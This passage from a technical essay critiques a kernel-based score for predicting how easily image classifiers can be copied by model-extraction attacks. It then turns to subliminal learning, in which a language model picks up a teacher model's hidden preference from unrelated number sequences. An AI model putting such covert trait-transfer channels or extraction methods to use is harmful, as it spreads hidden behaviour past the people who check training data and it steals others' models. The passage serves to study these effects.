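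Restoring the root is therefore only part of the repair. With whole-number limits, every network with Q at or below 1 gets M = 1, so the bound no longer distinguishes between these networks by their Q. For example, suppose there are ten classes and 50,000 queries, the untrained network outputs zero, and the 500,000 diagonal entries of Θ all equal 1. If the norm is 0.059, no class score can exceed 0.059, so the margins must also be small, and γ = 0.05 is a reasonable choice.

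| Limit on the norm | Value | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| Q, as printed | 0.0035 | 4% |
| √Q | 0.059 | 67% |
| √Q, rounded up to a whole number | 1 | 1,131% |

A bound above 100% is useless. Limits in steps of 0.01 would bring M down to 0.06, and would raise the last term of the bound only from about 1.8% to 2.7%. The complexity term would still be 68% instead of 4%. (The 0.00353 is itself an approximation, which Zhang and colleagues calculated from a sample of the training inputs, so these percentages are not estimates for ResNet20.)

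Rescaling the outputs also reveals the error. Multiplying all of both models' scores by 0.1 changes no predictions, so the fidelity gap stays the same. The margins shrink tenfold, so γ must too. √Q also shrinks tenfold, which leaves √Q/γ unchanged, as it should be. But Q shrinks a hundredfold, so the printed complexity term falls to a tenth of its value. Shrinking the scores further would make that term arbitrarily small without improving the surrogate's predictions.

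Rankings by MRC survive the correction, because networks have the same order by Q as by √Q.

### Which surrogates and queries the proof covers

Theorem 4.1 is stated for every function in the kernel's space, but its proof covers only functions with norm at most √Q, such as the solution of the regularised problem. Many other functions fit the same answers. Phuong and Lampert's students with added perpendicular vectors also fit the answers, but tended to disagree more with their teacher.

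The proof also assumes that the queries are independent random draws and that the victim does not depend on them. Harutyunyan and colleagues make this explicit by assuming a fixed teacher, but Zhang and colleagues let their attacker query the victim's training inputs. Suppose a victim predicts the true class on its training inputs and a wrong class everywhere else. A surrogate trained on its answers could match all N of them with large margins, and then predict the true class on new inputs, where it would always disagree with the victim. Querying new inputs would have revealed the victim's wrong predictions immediately.

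Nobody would deploy such a victim, but a valid proof has to rule it out, for instance by limiting the victim's complexity as well as the surrogate's. An attacker who draws fresh inputs from the same distribution does satisfy the assumption, so the corrected bound applies more naturally to this weaker attacker than to the attacker Zhang and colleagues describe.

### What the score measures

Q is the squared length of the projection of the victim's weight change, Δᵥ. The squared distance between the weight change and its projection is |Δᵥ|² − Q, so for a given victim, the distance falls as Q rises. In the three-weight example, Q grew with each query as the surrogate came closer to its victim. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret MRC as the "distance" itself, so that a low score would mean the surrogate has come close to the victim.

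Comparing two victims by Q can mislead in the same way. Suppose the first victim's weight change has a squared length of 10, of which the attacker captures 9, and the second's has a squared length of 4, of which the attacker captures 1. The second victim has the lower Q and so should be easier to copy, but the first surrogate is closer to its victim in squared distance (1 against 3) and in angle (18 degrees against 60). Ji and Zhu avoid the problem by dividing the captured length by the full length, or by tracking how fast it grows.

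The misreading affects one of the paper's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues calculated MRC for 400 random training inputs and for 400 with the largest and smallest margins. The second set scored lower. They concluded that such queries bring the surrogate's weight change closer to the victim's, and offered this as a theoretical explanation of why attackers benefit from choosing their queries. If the scores approximate Q well, the linear theory implies the opposite, because for the same victim a lower score means the queries captured less of the weight change. Choosing queries may still help attackers, but these scores do not explain why.

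A low MRC is better interpreted as a reason to expect that, other things being equal, a surrogate will generalise well from the answers it has. Because √Q limits the surrogate's kernel norm, it also limits how much the learned change in output can vary between inputs with similar gradients. If Q is small, agreement at the queries is more likely to carry over to nearby inputs. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) calls this preference for small norms an important learning bias and uses it to explain aspects of distillation.

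Other things may not be equal, since a victim with small outputs also has small margins. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe two cases in which the complexity term stays large however many queries there are. In one, the gradients at different inputs are all perpendicular, so the answer at one input gives no information about the answer at any other. In the other, the answers are random.

### A perfect copy from the training inputs

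The linear theory predicts much more than Theorem 4.1 when the attacker can query every training input. Gradient descent keeps Δᵥ in the span of the gradients at those inputs, so a surrogate that matches the victim at all of them recovers the whole weight change and equals the victim on every input. The fidelity gap is then zero for any Q.

The argument depends on four conditions:

- Both networks are exactly linear in their weights.
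- Both start from the same weights. Otherwise they have different initial outputs and different gradients.
- The surrogate minimises squared loss on exact, full-output answers, so that its training converges to weights that reproduce them. The victim may have used another loss, because its updates would still lie in the span.
- Neither network uses weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights towards zero during training. It adds a multiple of the initial weights to the weight change, and this multiple usually lies outside the span.

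Unlike ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, the penalty in the regularised problem pulls the surrogate towards its initial weights. This keeps the weight change in the span but prevents an exact fit, so the copy becomes perfect only as λ shrinks to zero. The attacker must also know every input used to train the victim. Developers often train image classifiers on randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each picture, as Harutyunyan and colleagues did, and each version has its own gradient.

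Zhang and colleagues write that even their worst-case attacker cannot replicate the victim perfectly, because the attacker lacks the true classes and training involves randomness. In the linear theory they then use, neither prevents perfect replication. The victim's answers contain everything the surrogate needs from the true classes, and reordering the data changes the path of the surrogate's training but not its end point.

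In their experiments, querying ResNet20 with all its training images produced a surrogate whose fidelity on test images peaked at 81.35%, far short of a perfect copy. The networks were of ordinary width, and the surrogate trained with cross-entropy loss for half as many passes through the data as the victim. These choices violated several conditions at once, so the result does not show which violation mattered most.

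### Why an upper bound cannot certify safety

If its assumptions hold, an upper bound of 10% on the fidelity gap guarantees the attacker at least 90% fidelity, so the victim model's owner has reason to worry. An upper bound of 90% guarantees only 10% fidelity, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because the true gap could still be zero.

For example, a linearised victim trained on random classes has such a large Q that the complexity term stays large even with many training inputs, so the bound is of little or no use. Yet an attacker who queries the training inputs under the four conditions copies the victim perfectly.

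Zhang and colleagues suggest that MRC could guide the search for new defences, which would make networks harder to copy by raising their MRC scores. Such a defence would raise an upper bound on disagreement, but would not necessarily raise the disagreement itself. High scores may still correlate with low fidelity in practice, but the theorem does not imply this.

The theorem also covers only one way of training the surrogate. Other attacks, such as the method of Barzilai and colleagues, which searches for the victim's training inputs as well as their coefficients, may do better with the same answers. To certify that a model is safe, its owner would need a lower bound on disagreement that holds for every attack within a stated query budget.

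## Does the kernel score predict which networks are easier to copy?

A score can rank networks usefully even if the bound behind it is loose, so MRC is worth testing empirically. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 16 image classifiers from four families: three ResNets, six WideResNets (ResNets with more channels in each layer), three DenseNets and four LeViTs, which use transformer layers. The networks have about 270,000 to 38 million weights. The researchers trained each on five datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Fashion-MNIST, STL-10 (larger photographs) and CelebA (faces).

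They then attacked all 80 victims in the same way. Each surrogate had its victim's architecture and trained for 100 passes through the victim's own training inputs, using the victim's probabilities as answers. They recorded each surrogate's highest fidelity on test images at any point in training. If MRC works, victims with lower scores should have surrogates with higher fidelity.

### From the theorem to a number

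The exact score requires the kernel matrix of all the training inputs, which takes over 1,000 GPU hours to compute on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a sample of 400 inputs (40 for CIFAR-100), half where the victim's margin is largest and half where it is smallest. They chose the two extremes because, in two known attacks, the average margin of the queries fell as the copy improved. They inferred that attackers learn a rough class boundary from easy inputs and refine it with hard ones.

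In the linear theory, the score levels off once there are enough inputs. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.00106 with 100 inputs to 0.00206 with 200 and 0.00353 with 400. Because the score was still growing almost in proportion to the number of inputs, and more than 49,000 inputs were left out, the 400-input score is not an estimate of the score for the full dataset.

They also take the gradients from the trained network, whereas the theorem uses those at the initial weights. They do this because the kernel of an ordinary network changes a lot early in training and then settles. *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* describes it as a conjecture that this late kernel approximates what the network has learned. Researchers have checked the conjecture in some cases but don't know in general when it holds. Using the trained network's gradients breaks the link between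 the score and the projected weight change. In the two-weight network f(x) = a·w·x, the initial gradients give an output change that is 0.01x too small, and the final gradients give one that is 0.01x too large.

The third departure is that Zhang and colleagues raise every kernel-matrix eigenvalue below 0.5 to 0.5. Each eigenvector contributes to MRC the squared component of the output change along it, divided by its eigenvalue, so tiny eigenvalues make the score unstable. A component of 0.1 with an eigenvalue of 0.001 would contribute 10 to the exact score, but contributes only 0.02 with the floor of 0.5. Among the ResNets on CIFAR-10, the correlation between MRC and fidelity varied with the floor, from −0.94 at 0.5 to −0.78 at 0.05 and −0.32 at 5.

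The floor should make every matrix positive-definite, yet they report that only 87.5% of the models had positive-definite matrices at 0.5. Rounding errors as large as the floor itself could explain this. Some scores also behave in ways that the floor cannot explain. For DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100, MRC fell from 0.00453 with 20 inputs to 0.00009 with 40. If the 40 inputs include the original 20, as the selection rule implies, the score should not fall by more than half. (Adding 0.5 to every eigenvalue instead would give a score that never falls, and the two versions differ by at most a factor of two.)

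Finally, they measure the output change in probabilities instead of logits to keep the score stable. However, the linearisation applies to the logits, and probabilities are a nonlinear function of them. Probabilities also hide differences between victims. An untrained ten-class network gives each class a probability of roughly 0.1, and a well-trained one gives the true class nearly 1 on most of its training inputs. The output changes of two accurate victims are therefore almost the same, so any difference in MRC comes mainly from their kernels.

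### Comparing networks in pairs

To test the score, Zhang and colleagues paired networks trained on the same dataset. They then trained a small neural network to predict which victim in each pair was copied with higher fidelity, given the victims' MRC scores, their accuracies on test images, or both. They counted each pair in both orders, which gave 1,200 comparisons, and kept 20% for testing.

| Test comparisons | Victim accuracy | MRC | Both |
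|---|---|---|---|
| Same family (54) | 53.70% | 88.89% | 79.63% |
| Different families (186) | 89.78% | 55.38% | 93.01% |
| All pairs (240) | 85.00% | 70.42% | 89.58% |

MRC predicts well within families, where accuracy is little better than chance, and the reverse is true between families. Using both gives the best result over all 240 pairs, but predicts only 11 more of them correctly than accuracy alone. Within families, using both predicts five fewer of the 54 pairs correctly than MRC alone.

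Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they kept both orders of each pair together when they divided the data. If they divided it at random, about four in five test comparisons also appeared in the training data in reverse order, so the small network could have memorised the answer and reversed it. Keeping both orders together would not fully solve the problem, because each victim appears in 15 pairs and would usually still be in both the training and test data. Testing on a dataset left out of training would be cleaner.

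The published scores allow a simpler check that needs no training, which is to predict that the victim in each pair with the lower MRC, or with the higher accuracy, has the higher fidelity. The results over all 600 pairs are below.

| Pairs | Lower MRC correct | Higher accuracy correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same family (135) | 114 (84%) | 79 (59%) |
| Different families, no LeViT (225) | 175 (78%) | 191 (85%) |
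| LeViT against another family (240) | 76 (32%) | 227 (95%) |

The within-family result therefore doesn't depend on the data split. MRC is also somewhat informative between families, but only if the LeViTs are excluded.

### Why the LeViTs break the ranking

On CIFAR-10, the four LeViTs have the lowest fidelities, between 72% and 73%, but also some of the lowest MRC scores. The simple rule is wrong in 47 of the 48 comparisons between a LeViT and another network. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to NTK theory's trouble capturing how transformers differ from the other designs.

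The LeViT surrogates may have agreed poorly with their victims simply because they had not finished training. LeViTs learn slowly, so the researchers trained the LeViT victims for 400 epochs and the other victims for 200, but they trained every surrogate for only 100. If undertraining lowered the agreement, the measured fidelity reflects how fast an architecture learns as much as how well its victim resists copying.

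MRC also omits the kernel's trace, which matters when kernels differ in size. The corrected complexity term in the bound contains √Q × √Tr(Θ). If all of a network's gradients grow so that every kernel entry doubles, Q halves and the trace doubles, so the product stays the same. MRC includes only Q, so it halves even though the bound is unchanged. Larger networks have more terms in each inner product, which tends to enlarge the kernel unless something in the network scales the terms down. On CIFAR-10, the seven networks with fewer than 3 million weights all score at least 0.0035, and the nine with more than 4 million all score below 0.0021. However, Zhang and colleagues found only a weak correlation of −0.28 between fidelity and the number of weights.

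### How much the within-family result proves

The WideResNets provide 75 of the 135 within-family pairs because they are the largest family. The network with the lower MRC is easier to copy in 84 of the 90 pairs of ResNets or WideResNets, but in only 30 of the 45 pairs of DenseNets or LeViTs.

Much of the success with the first two families reflects their width and depth. Zhang and colleagues trained 22-layer WideResNets in three widths, and on all five datasets the wider network had higher fidelity and lower MRC. Guessing that the wider network is easier to copy, or the shallower one when widths are equal, would be correct for 78 of those 90 pairs. This rule has an unfair advantage because it was chosen after seeing the results, but it needs no kernel, and MRC is right about only six more pairs.

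Small families also make the reported correlations look stronger than they are. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between MRC and fidelity is −1 for the three ResNets. Three networks can be ordered in only six ways, so a score unrelated to fidelity would produce this result by chance one time in six. Some orderings depend on tiny differences. The fidelities of DenseNet121 and DenseNet169 on CIFAR-10 are 89.12% and 89.24%, a gap of 12 test images out of 10,000. Zhang and colleagues report one fidelity for each network, and a second run with different random seeds could easily reverse the order of such a pair.

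### Other attacks and a possible defence

An owner usually doesn't know which attack to expect, so Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the predictions hold for other attacks. They kept the comparison network they had already trained and changed the attack. In one test the victim returned only labels, and in another the attacker queried CIFAR-10 victims with CIFAR-100 images. In two more tests the attacker had 20,000 queries. It used them on the inputs the surrogate was most uncertain about in one test, and on a set that covered the available data evenly (the K-center method) in the other.

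| Attack | Accuracy, all pairs | MRC, all pairs | Both, all pairs | MRC, same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only answers | 91.67% | 51.67% | 92.08% | 68.52% |
| CIFAR-100 images as queries | 88.33% | 55.00% | 90.42% | 75.93% |
| Most uncertain inputs | 91.25% | 52.50% | 91.25% | 72.22% |
| Evenly spread inputs | 90.00% | 52.50% | 91.25% | 72.22% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their metrics remain effective. This is true of accuracy, but MRC alone is barely better than chance over all pairs, and combining it with accuracy yields zero to five more correct predictions out of 240 than accuracy alone. MRC is somewhat useful within families, though accuracy still does slightly better there with label-only answers, at 72.22%.

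They also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, as a defence. It raised MRC and lowered fidelity for all three ResNets on CIFAR-10. For ResNet20, MRC rose from 0.00353 to 0.01418 and fidelity fell from 81.35% to 77.37%. But the victim's accuracy also fell, from 90.94% to 77.59%, and the other two ResNets lost 10 and 15 points. The drop in accuracy alone would have predicted the lower fidelity, so the test cannot show whether MRC or accuracy explains it. Adversarial training is also a poor defence here, since it lowered ResNet20's accuracy by 13 points and the attacker's fidelity by only 4.

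The practical argument for MRC is that calculating it is faster than running an attack. For a network of nearly 40 million weights, calculating MRC from 100 inputs took 269 seconds, while training a surrogate took 2,980 seconds (about 50 minutes). However, MRC needed 400 inputs to correctly rank the LeViTs, which include the largest network in the study, on CIFAR-10. With 100 inputs, the rank correlation was only −0.33. An owner who can wait 50 minutes could instead run the attack and measure the fidelity directly.

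### Why the copies are far from exact

The attacker in the main experiment queried every training input, so the linear theory predicts exact copies, but the measured fidelities on CIFAR-10 ranged from 71.82% to 89.69%. The networks' ordinary width, the surrogates' short training and any cropping or mirroring of the victims' training images could all contribute to the gap. The surrogates may also have started from different weights from the victims, since Zhang and colleagues mention only a shared architecture and training settings for the experiments. Weight decay is a less likely cause, because they used PyTorch's default settings, under which the standard optimiser applies none.

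Some of the networks also violate the over-parameterisation assumption. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so the victim produces 500,000 outputs on its training data. ResNet20 has only 272,474 weights and ResNet32 has 466,906. With fewer weights than outputs, their full kernel matrices have no inverse. The formula for MRC requires one, so the full score is undefined for these networks. The same is true of eight of the 16 networks on CIFAR-100, where there are 5 million outputs. The shortage of weights does not explain the imperfect copies, because a linear attacker's task is easier when it has more equations than unknowns.

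### What else governs the success of a copy

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) varied the attack instead of the victim. It tested 180 combinations of surrogate architecture, query data, query budget and selection method on each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, which returned only labels. One victim was SimpleNet, which has about 5 million weights. A SimpleNet surrogate trained from scratch on 45,000 of the original inputs reached 90.61% fidelity. None of the 16 surrogates in the MRC experiments did as well on CIFAR-10, although they had more inputs and received the victim's full outputs. The MRC experiments therefore don't measure the most an attacker can achieve, and the training recipe probably matters a great deal.

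Oliynyk and colleagues also explain why victim accuracy predicts fidelity. Surrogates learn a victim's correct predictions much better than its mistakes. The SimpleNet surrogate matched 94.83% of its victim's correct predictions but only 43.57% of the wrong ones. If A is the victim's accuracy, and c and w are the shares of its correct and wrong predictions that the surrogate reproduces, then

fidelity = A·c + (1 − A)·w.

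With c = 98% and w = 40%, raising A from 80% to 90% raises fidelity from 86.4% to 92.2%. When accuracies differ widely, as they do between families, A can be the main reason fidelity differs. Within a family, A hardly varies, and differences in c can matter more. From ResNet20 to ResNet44, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.94% to 92.41%, while fidelity fell by a percentage point.

Fidelity can exceed the victim's accuracy, although Oliynyk and colleagues call that accuracy a limit on fidelity. In their own results, a ResNet-34 surrogate reached 91.95% fidelity to SimpleNet, whose accuracy is 91.76%. In the MRC experiments, fidelity was higher than accuracy for all 16 CelebA victims, by as much as 8.6 points.

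A more accurate victim isn't always easier to copy either. Two of their victims were ResNet-34 networks, one trained from scratch to 93.61% accuracy and the other trained to 97.14% from weights learned on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. ResNet-34 surrogates copied the second more faithfully (96.84% against 93.50%), but they also started from ImageNet weights, which may have helped. SimpleNet surrogates trained from scratch copied the second slightly less faithfully (90.33% against 91.41%), and the gap was wider when the queries were artificial images (51.01% against 68.34%).

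For a fixed victim, the choice of queries had a large effect on fidelity. ResNet-18 surrogates of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch reached 93.40% fidelity with 45,000 original inputs, 89.64% with similar photographs from another dataset, and 77.28% with artificial images. With 1,000 original inputs, they reached 82.50%. Choosing artificial images by active learning, which uses the current surrogate to pick each batch of queries, raised fidelity from 73.40% to 78.55% at 10,000 queries. The best surrogate architecture depended on the number of queries. ResNet-18 beat ResNet-34 by almost four points with 1,000 queries but was slightly worse with 45,000.

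These results come from only three victims and one dataset. Still, changing the query images alone shifted fidelity by 16 points, while fidelity differed by about one point among the three ResNets that MRC ranked perfectly on CIFAR-10.

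## What changes if the copy starts from different initial weights?

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's initial weights has to start the surrogate from different ones. Zhang and colleagues assumed that both models start from the same weights. In the linear theory, dropping this assumption adds one term to the surrogate's error, so the attacker can no longer get a perfect copy from the training inputs.

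### The error when the starts differ

Suppose the victim and surrogate have the same kernel but compute different functions, v₀ and s₀, before training. Training changes the victim's output by c, so the trained victim computes v₀ + c. The attacker receives exact answers, and the surrogate minimises squared loss without a penalty. At each query, training has to change the surrogate's output by v₀ + c − s₀, the difference between the victim's answer and the surrogate's untrained output.

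For any function h, let Ph be the function with the smallest kernel norm that equals h at every query. This is the projection from the shared-start case, written for functions instead of weight changes. Let Rh = h − Ph be the part of h that the queries leave open. The trained surrogate computes s₀ + P(v₀ + c − s₀), so the victim's output minus the surrogate's is

R(c + v₀ − s₀).

If the copy starts from different initial weights, the queries must also determine the difference between the two networks' random initial functions, v₀ and s₀. With shared initial weights, these functions cancel and the error is Rc.

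An attacker who queries all the victim's training inputs makes Rc zero, because c is a combination of kernel functions centred on those inputs. But v₀ − s₀ usually isn't such a combination, so R(v₀ − s₀) remains. In the three-weight example, querying A and C gave a perfect copy. For those two queries, R takes a simple form at B:

Rh(B) = h(B) − h(A) + h(C).

Training changed the victim's outputs at A, B and C by 3, 1 and 2, so Rc(B) = 1 − 3 + 2 = 0. Now suppose the victim's untrained output is higher than the surrogate's by 0.4 at A and 0.2 at C, and lower by 0.3 at B. The error at B is then −0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.5, so the surrogate's output there is 0.5 too high. The surrogate matches the victim's answers at A and C exactly, but fitting them has increased the mismatch at B from 0.3 to 0.5.

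The initial weights matter only when the answers don't fully determine the copy's weights. For a linear model, d independent queries determine every weight, so R is zero and any initial weights lead to the same copy. With fewer queries, the copy depends on its initial weights. The perpendicular vectors that Phuong and Lampert added to their students had the same effect as different initial weights.

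Attackers can remove s₀, the surrogate's untrained output, by subtracting it from the surrogate's predictions during and after training. The error is then R(c + v₀), which still contains v₀, the victim's untrained function, which the attacker doesn't know. In the infinite-width limit, v₀ need not have a finite kernel norm, so the supervision complexity Q of the full answers may keep growing as the attacker adds queries.

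### Why infinite width doesn't remove the difference

In the toy network with m hidden units, whose weights start at +1 or −1 at random, the untrained output is the sum of the products aᵢwᵢ, multiplied by x/√m. Each product is +1 or −1, so the sum typically has a size of about √m, and dividing by √m leaves an output of about the size of x at every width. A new random draw gives a different function, however wide the network is. The kernel, by contrast, is an average over the hidden units:

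k(x, x′) = (a₁² + w₁² + … + a_m² + w_m²)·xx′ / m.

With weights of +1 and −1, the kernel equals 2xx′ exactly. If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the coefficient of xx′ averages 2, with a standard deviation of 2/√m for m units, which is 0.2 for 100 units and 0.02 for 10,000. Widening two independent networks therefore brings their kernels closer together but does not make their untrained outputs more similar.

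Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separated these two effects in ensembles, which are groups of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. In an extraction attack, the ensemble would be several surrogates trained on the same answers. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the variance due to the untrained functions remains at infinite width, while the terms due to random kernels shrink in proportion to 1/width. Their proof covers one hidden layer and assumes that the kernel's randomness is uncorrelated with the untrained output. For deeper networks they gave an informal argument, and ensembles of 100 linearised networks trained on parts of CIFAR-10 and MNIST showed the same scaling.

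An attacker could train several copies from different initial weights to see where they disagree, but two copies with the same kernel can agree closely at an input where both are wrong. They differ only by R applied to the difference between their untrained functions, because the victim's learned change cancels out.

At finite width, the formula for the error still holds if P and R use the surrogate's kernel, but c is built from the victim's kernel. Even if both networks start with the same outputs and the attacker queries every training input, the surrogate combines slightly different functions, so it will usually fail to match c between the queries.

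### Why comparing weights stops making sense

With a shared start, the distance between the two weight changes measures how much the attacker has missed. With separate starts it doesn't, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Take the network

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x),

with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (2, 3). Swapping the two units gives incoming weights (−1, 1) and outgoing weights (3, 2). The function is the same, but the distance between the two lists of weights is √10, or about 3.2, while each list has a length of only 3.9. Averaging the lists gives incoming weights of zero, and a network that outputs 0 everywhere. A layer of just ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

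A shared start avoids this problem as long as the weights move little, because each unit stays near its initial values and the fifth unit of the victim still corresponds to the fifth unit of the surrogate. Networks with independent starts have no such correspondence, and their initial weights are much further apart than either network's weights move in training. In the toy network with 10,000 units, two random starts are typically about 200 apart, whereas the weight change that raised the output by 1 had a length of 0.71.

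Ji and Zhu's angle between the two weight changes is not very informative when the two networks start from different initial weights. R(c + v₀ − s₀) is still meaningful because it compares outputs.

### Varying the random seeds separately

Jagielski and colleagues measured how much the initial weights mattered in one ordinary network trained on clothing images. The table separates the seed for the initial weights from the seed for the order of the training data. It also gives agreement on adversarial images, which are test images altered slightly to mislead the victim. They ran each combination ten times.

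| Inputs | Same weights and order | Same order only | Same weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Sharing the initial weights alone brought no benefit on any of the three sets. Agreement improved only when the data order matched too, which let the surrogate follow almost the same path as the victim. The linear theory predicts that sharing the initial weights should be enough, because the order of the data doesn't affect where linearised training ends. In a nonlinear network, however, training from the same initial weights can reach different solutions when the order changes.

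The improvement was also mostly on unusual inputs. On test images the four figures are within 0.6 points of each other, so an attacker who cares only about ordinary inputs would have gained almost nothing from knowing the initial weights. Jagielski and Papernot concluded that training alone could not produce a functionally equivalent copy, so they tried to recover the weights directly.

### Learning a task from unrelated answers

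Starting from the same initial weights can have a far larger effect on outputs that the attacker never queries. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait from the sequences and trained a second copy of the model on them. The second copy also came to prefer owls, an effect they named subliminal learning. As in distillation, the first model is called the teacher and the second the student.

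Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier. Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their teacher had 13 outputs and learned to classify MNIST digits with ten of them. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the other three outputs, on images of random noise. Its training included no digit images and none of the teacher's digit outputs, yet it classified 55.28% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across runs.

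Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a single training step. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, summarise it as follows: if teacher and student share their initial weights, a gradient step that matches the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, never moves the student away from the teacher's own update. With squared loss the reason takes two lines. Let the teacher's weight change be Δₜ, small enough for the linear approximation to hold. At query xᵢ, the teacher's output exceeds the student's by φ(xᵢ)·Δₜ, so a student step of size η is

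Δₛ = η Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ)·Δₜ) φ(xᵢ).

Its inner product with the teacher's change is

Δₛ·Δₜ = η Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ)·Δₜ)² ≥ 0.

A sum of squares cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on any of the queried outputs. If Δₜ was one gradient step on the teacher's own loss, then any small move that has a positive inner product with Δₜ also lowers that loss. This holds even if the loss concerns digits and the queried outputs concern noise, because both depend on the same weights.

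The guarantee applies only to the teacher's loss as a whole, so the student's individual predictions can still move in the opposite direction from the teacher's. In the three-weight example, a student that trains on B alone takes a step of η(0, 1, 1). This step lowers the student's output by 2η at an input with gradient (1, 0, −2), where the teacher's output rose by 2.

When the student and teacher start from different initial weights, the student's step depends on v₀ − s₀ as well as on Δₜ, and it follows the student's gradients, which differ from the teacher's. The inner product therefore no longer reduces to squares and can have either sign.

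### A kernel account, and how far it reaches

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, restated the argument in terms of outputs, which avoids comparing weights. They call the extra outputs ghost outputs. Suppose the teacher takes one training step on a digit, which pushes its class scores in a direction d. Because the hidden layers are shared between the two sets of outputs, the step also changes the ghost outputs on a noise image, by an amount proportional to Mᵀd for some matrix M. When the student matches the new ghost outputs, its class scores on the digit change in proportion to

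M(Mᵀd).

The inner product of this change with d is |Mᵀd|², which again cannot be negative. The entries of M come from a kernel that compares the network's gradients at the digit and at the noise image. The same matrix appears in both directions because the two models have the same hidden weights and output layers. With different initial weights, the student would apply a different matrix, and the scores could change in any direction.

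Their experiments on MNIST fit this account. A student that started from the teacher's initial weights reached 75.16% accuracy, while one that started from different weights reached 9.52%. Training only the hidden layers gave 73.11%, whereas training only the ghost output layer left accuracy at chance.

They also argue that the number of ghost outputs limits what can pass to the student, because it limits the rank of M. But that limit applies to each noise image separately, and different images have different matrices, whose effects add up. Brockers and colleagues found that a student trained on many noise images reached about 83% accuracy with a single ghost output.

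Both versions of the argument assume that the models are still close to their shared initial weights. For longer training, Li and colleagues separate out a term that keeps the form M(Mᵀd) and treat the rest as noise that averages out, though they do not prove that it does.

Kitkana and Arora found that on about 78% of steps, the student's update also reduced its digit loss to first order. The two gradients were almost perpendicular on average, with a cosine of 0.0075. When they removed any component that reduced digit loss from each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, though the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. The intervention left in components that increased digit loss, so it did more than cancel the benefit, but it does show that the small alignment drives the learning in this experiment.

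The effect also weakens as the teacher's weights move further from the shared starting point. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, varied the teacher's learning rate in ordinary networks and simulated quantum ones. Raising the rate at first improved both teacher and student, but the student got worse once the teacher's weights had moved too far from the start.

A shared start isn't sufficient either, as another experiment by Zhang and Chen shows. Teacher and student both began from a network trained on digits and clothing. The teacher then learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student copied only the teacher's digit scores on digit images. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, practically none of the confusion passed to the student. In a fully connected network with four hidden units, the student's rate of confusion was about 41% of the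 teacher's, and wider networks passed on less. Zhang and Chen's explanation, which uses the same kind of projection as the extraction theory, is that the student can recover only the part of the teacher's weight change that affects the queried outputs.

### Is the shared start necessary?

Li and colleagues call shared initial weights a strict prerequisite for subliminal learning, but Brockers and colleagues dispute this. They gave the student new random weights one part at a time, with 20 runs for each variant. Students with new random weights in all their hidden layers still learned to classify digits if there were enough extra outputs. A convolutional student even learned from a fully connected teacher. But new weights in the layer for the extra outputs severely reduced the effect, and new weights in the layer for the digit scores eliminated it.

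The student needs the output layers to interpret the teacher's answers. Each extra output is a weighted sum of the teacher's last hidden layer, with known weights. If there are at least as many independent extra outputs as units in that layer, the answers determine the units' values exactly, and the student can learn to reproduce them from any initial hidden-layer weights. If the student's digit layer resembles the teacher's trained one, it then converts those values into digit scores. This is ordinary learning from many examples and doesn't depend on the alignment in the one-step theorem. The student also has to generalise from noise to digits, and very wide students mostly failed at this because they overfitted the noise.

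The two sets of results are compatible. The student in Li and colleagues' failed run started from entirely different weights, and Brockers and colleagues also predict failure when the hidden layers and the extra output layer both start from new weights. Sharing every initial weight is enough for the one-step guarantee, but a student that shares only the output layers can still learn by another route.

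Ordinary model extraction depends even less on shared initial weights, because the surrogate trains on the class scores that the attacker wants to copy and can fit its own output layer to them. For example, a ResNet-34 surrogate copied SimpleNet well, even though the two could not have had the same initial weights because their architectures differ.

### Language models with different origins

For language models, the starting point in the theorem is the model that developers fine-tune (train further for a particular purpose), not the random weights from which the original training began. Two models that began with the same random weights but were trained on different data are therefore different starting points.

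Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied both kinds of sharing in two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on number sequences from these teachers and control students on sequences from models without the preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median gain among those students in percentage points.

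| What teacher and student share before fine-tuning | Pythia: share | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

("Training data" means the order of the data for Pythia and the choice of texts for OLMo.)

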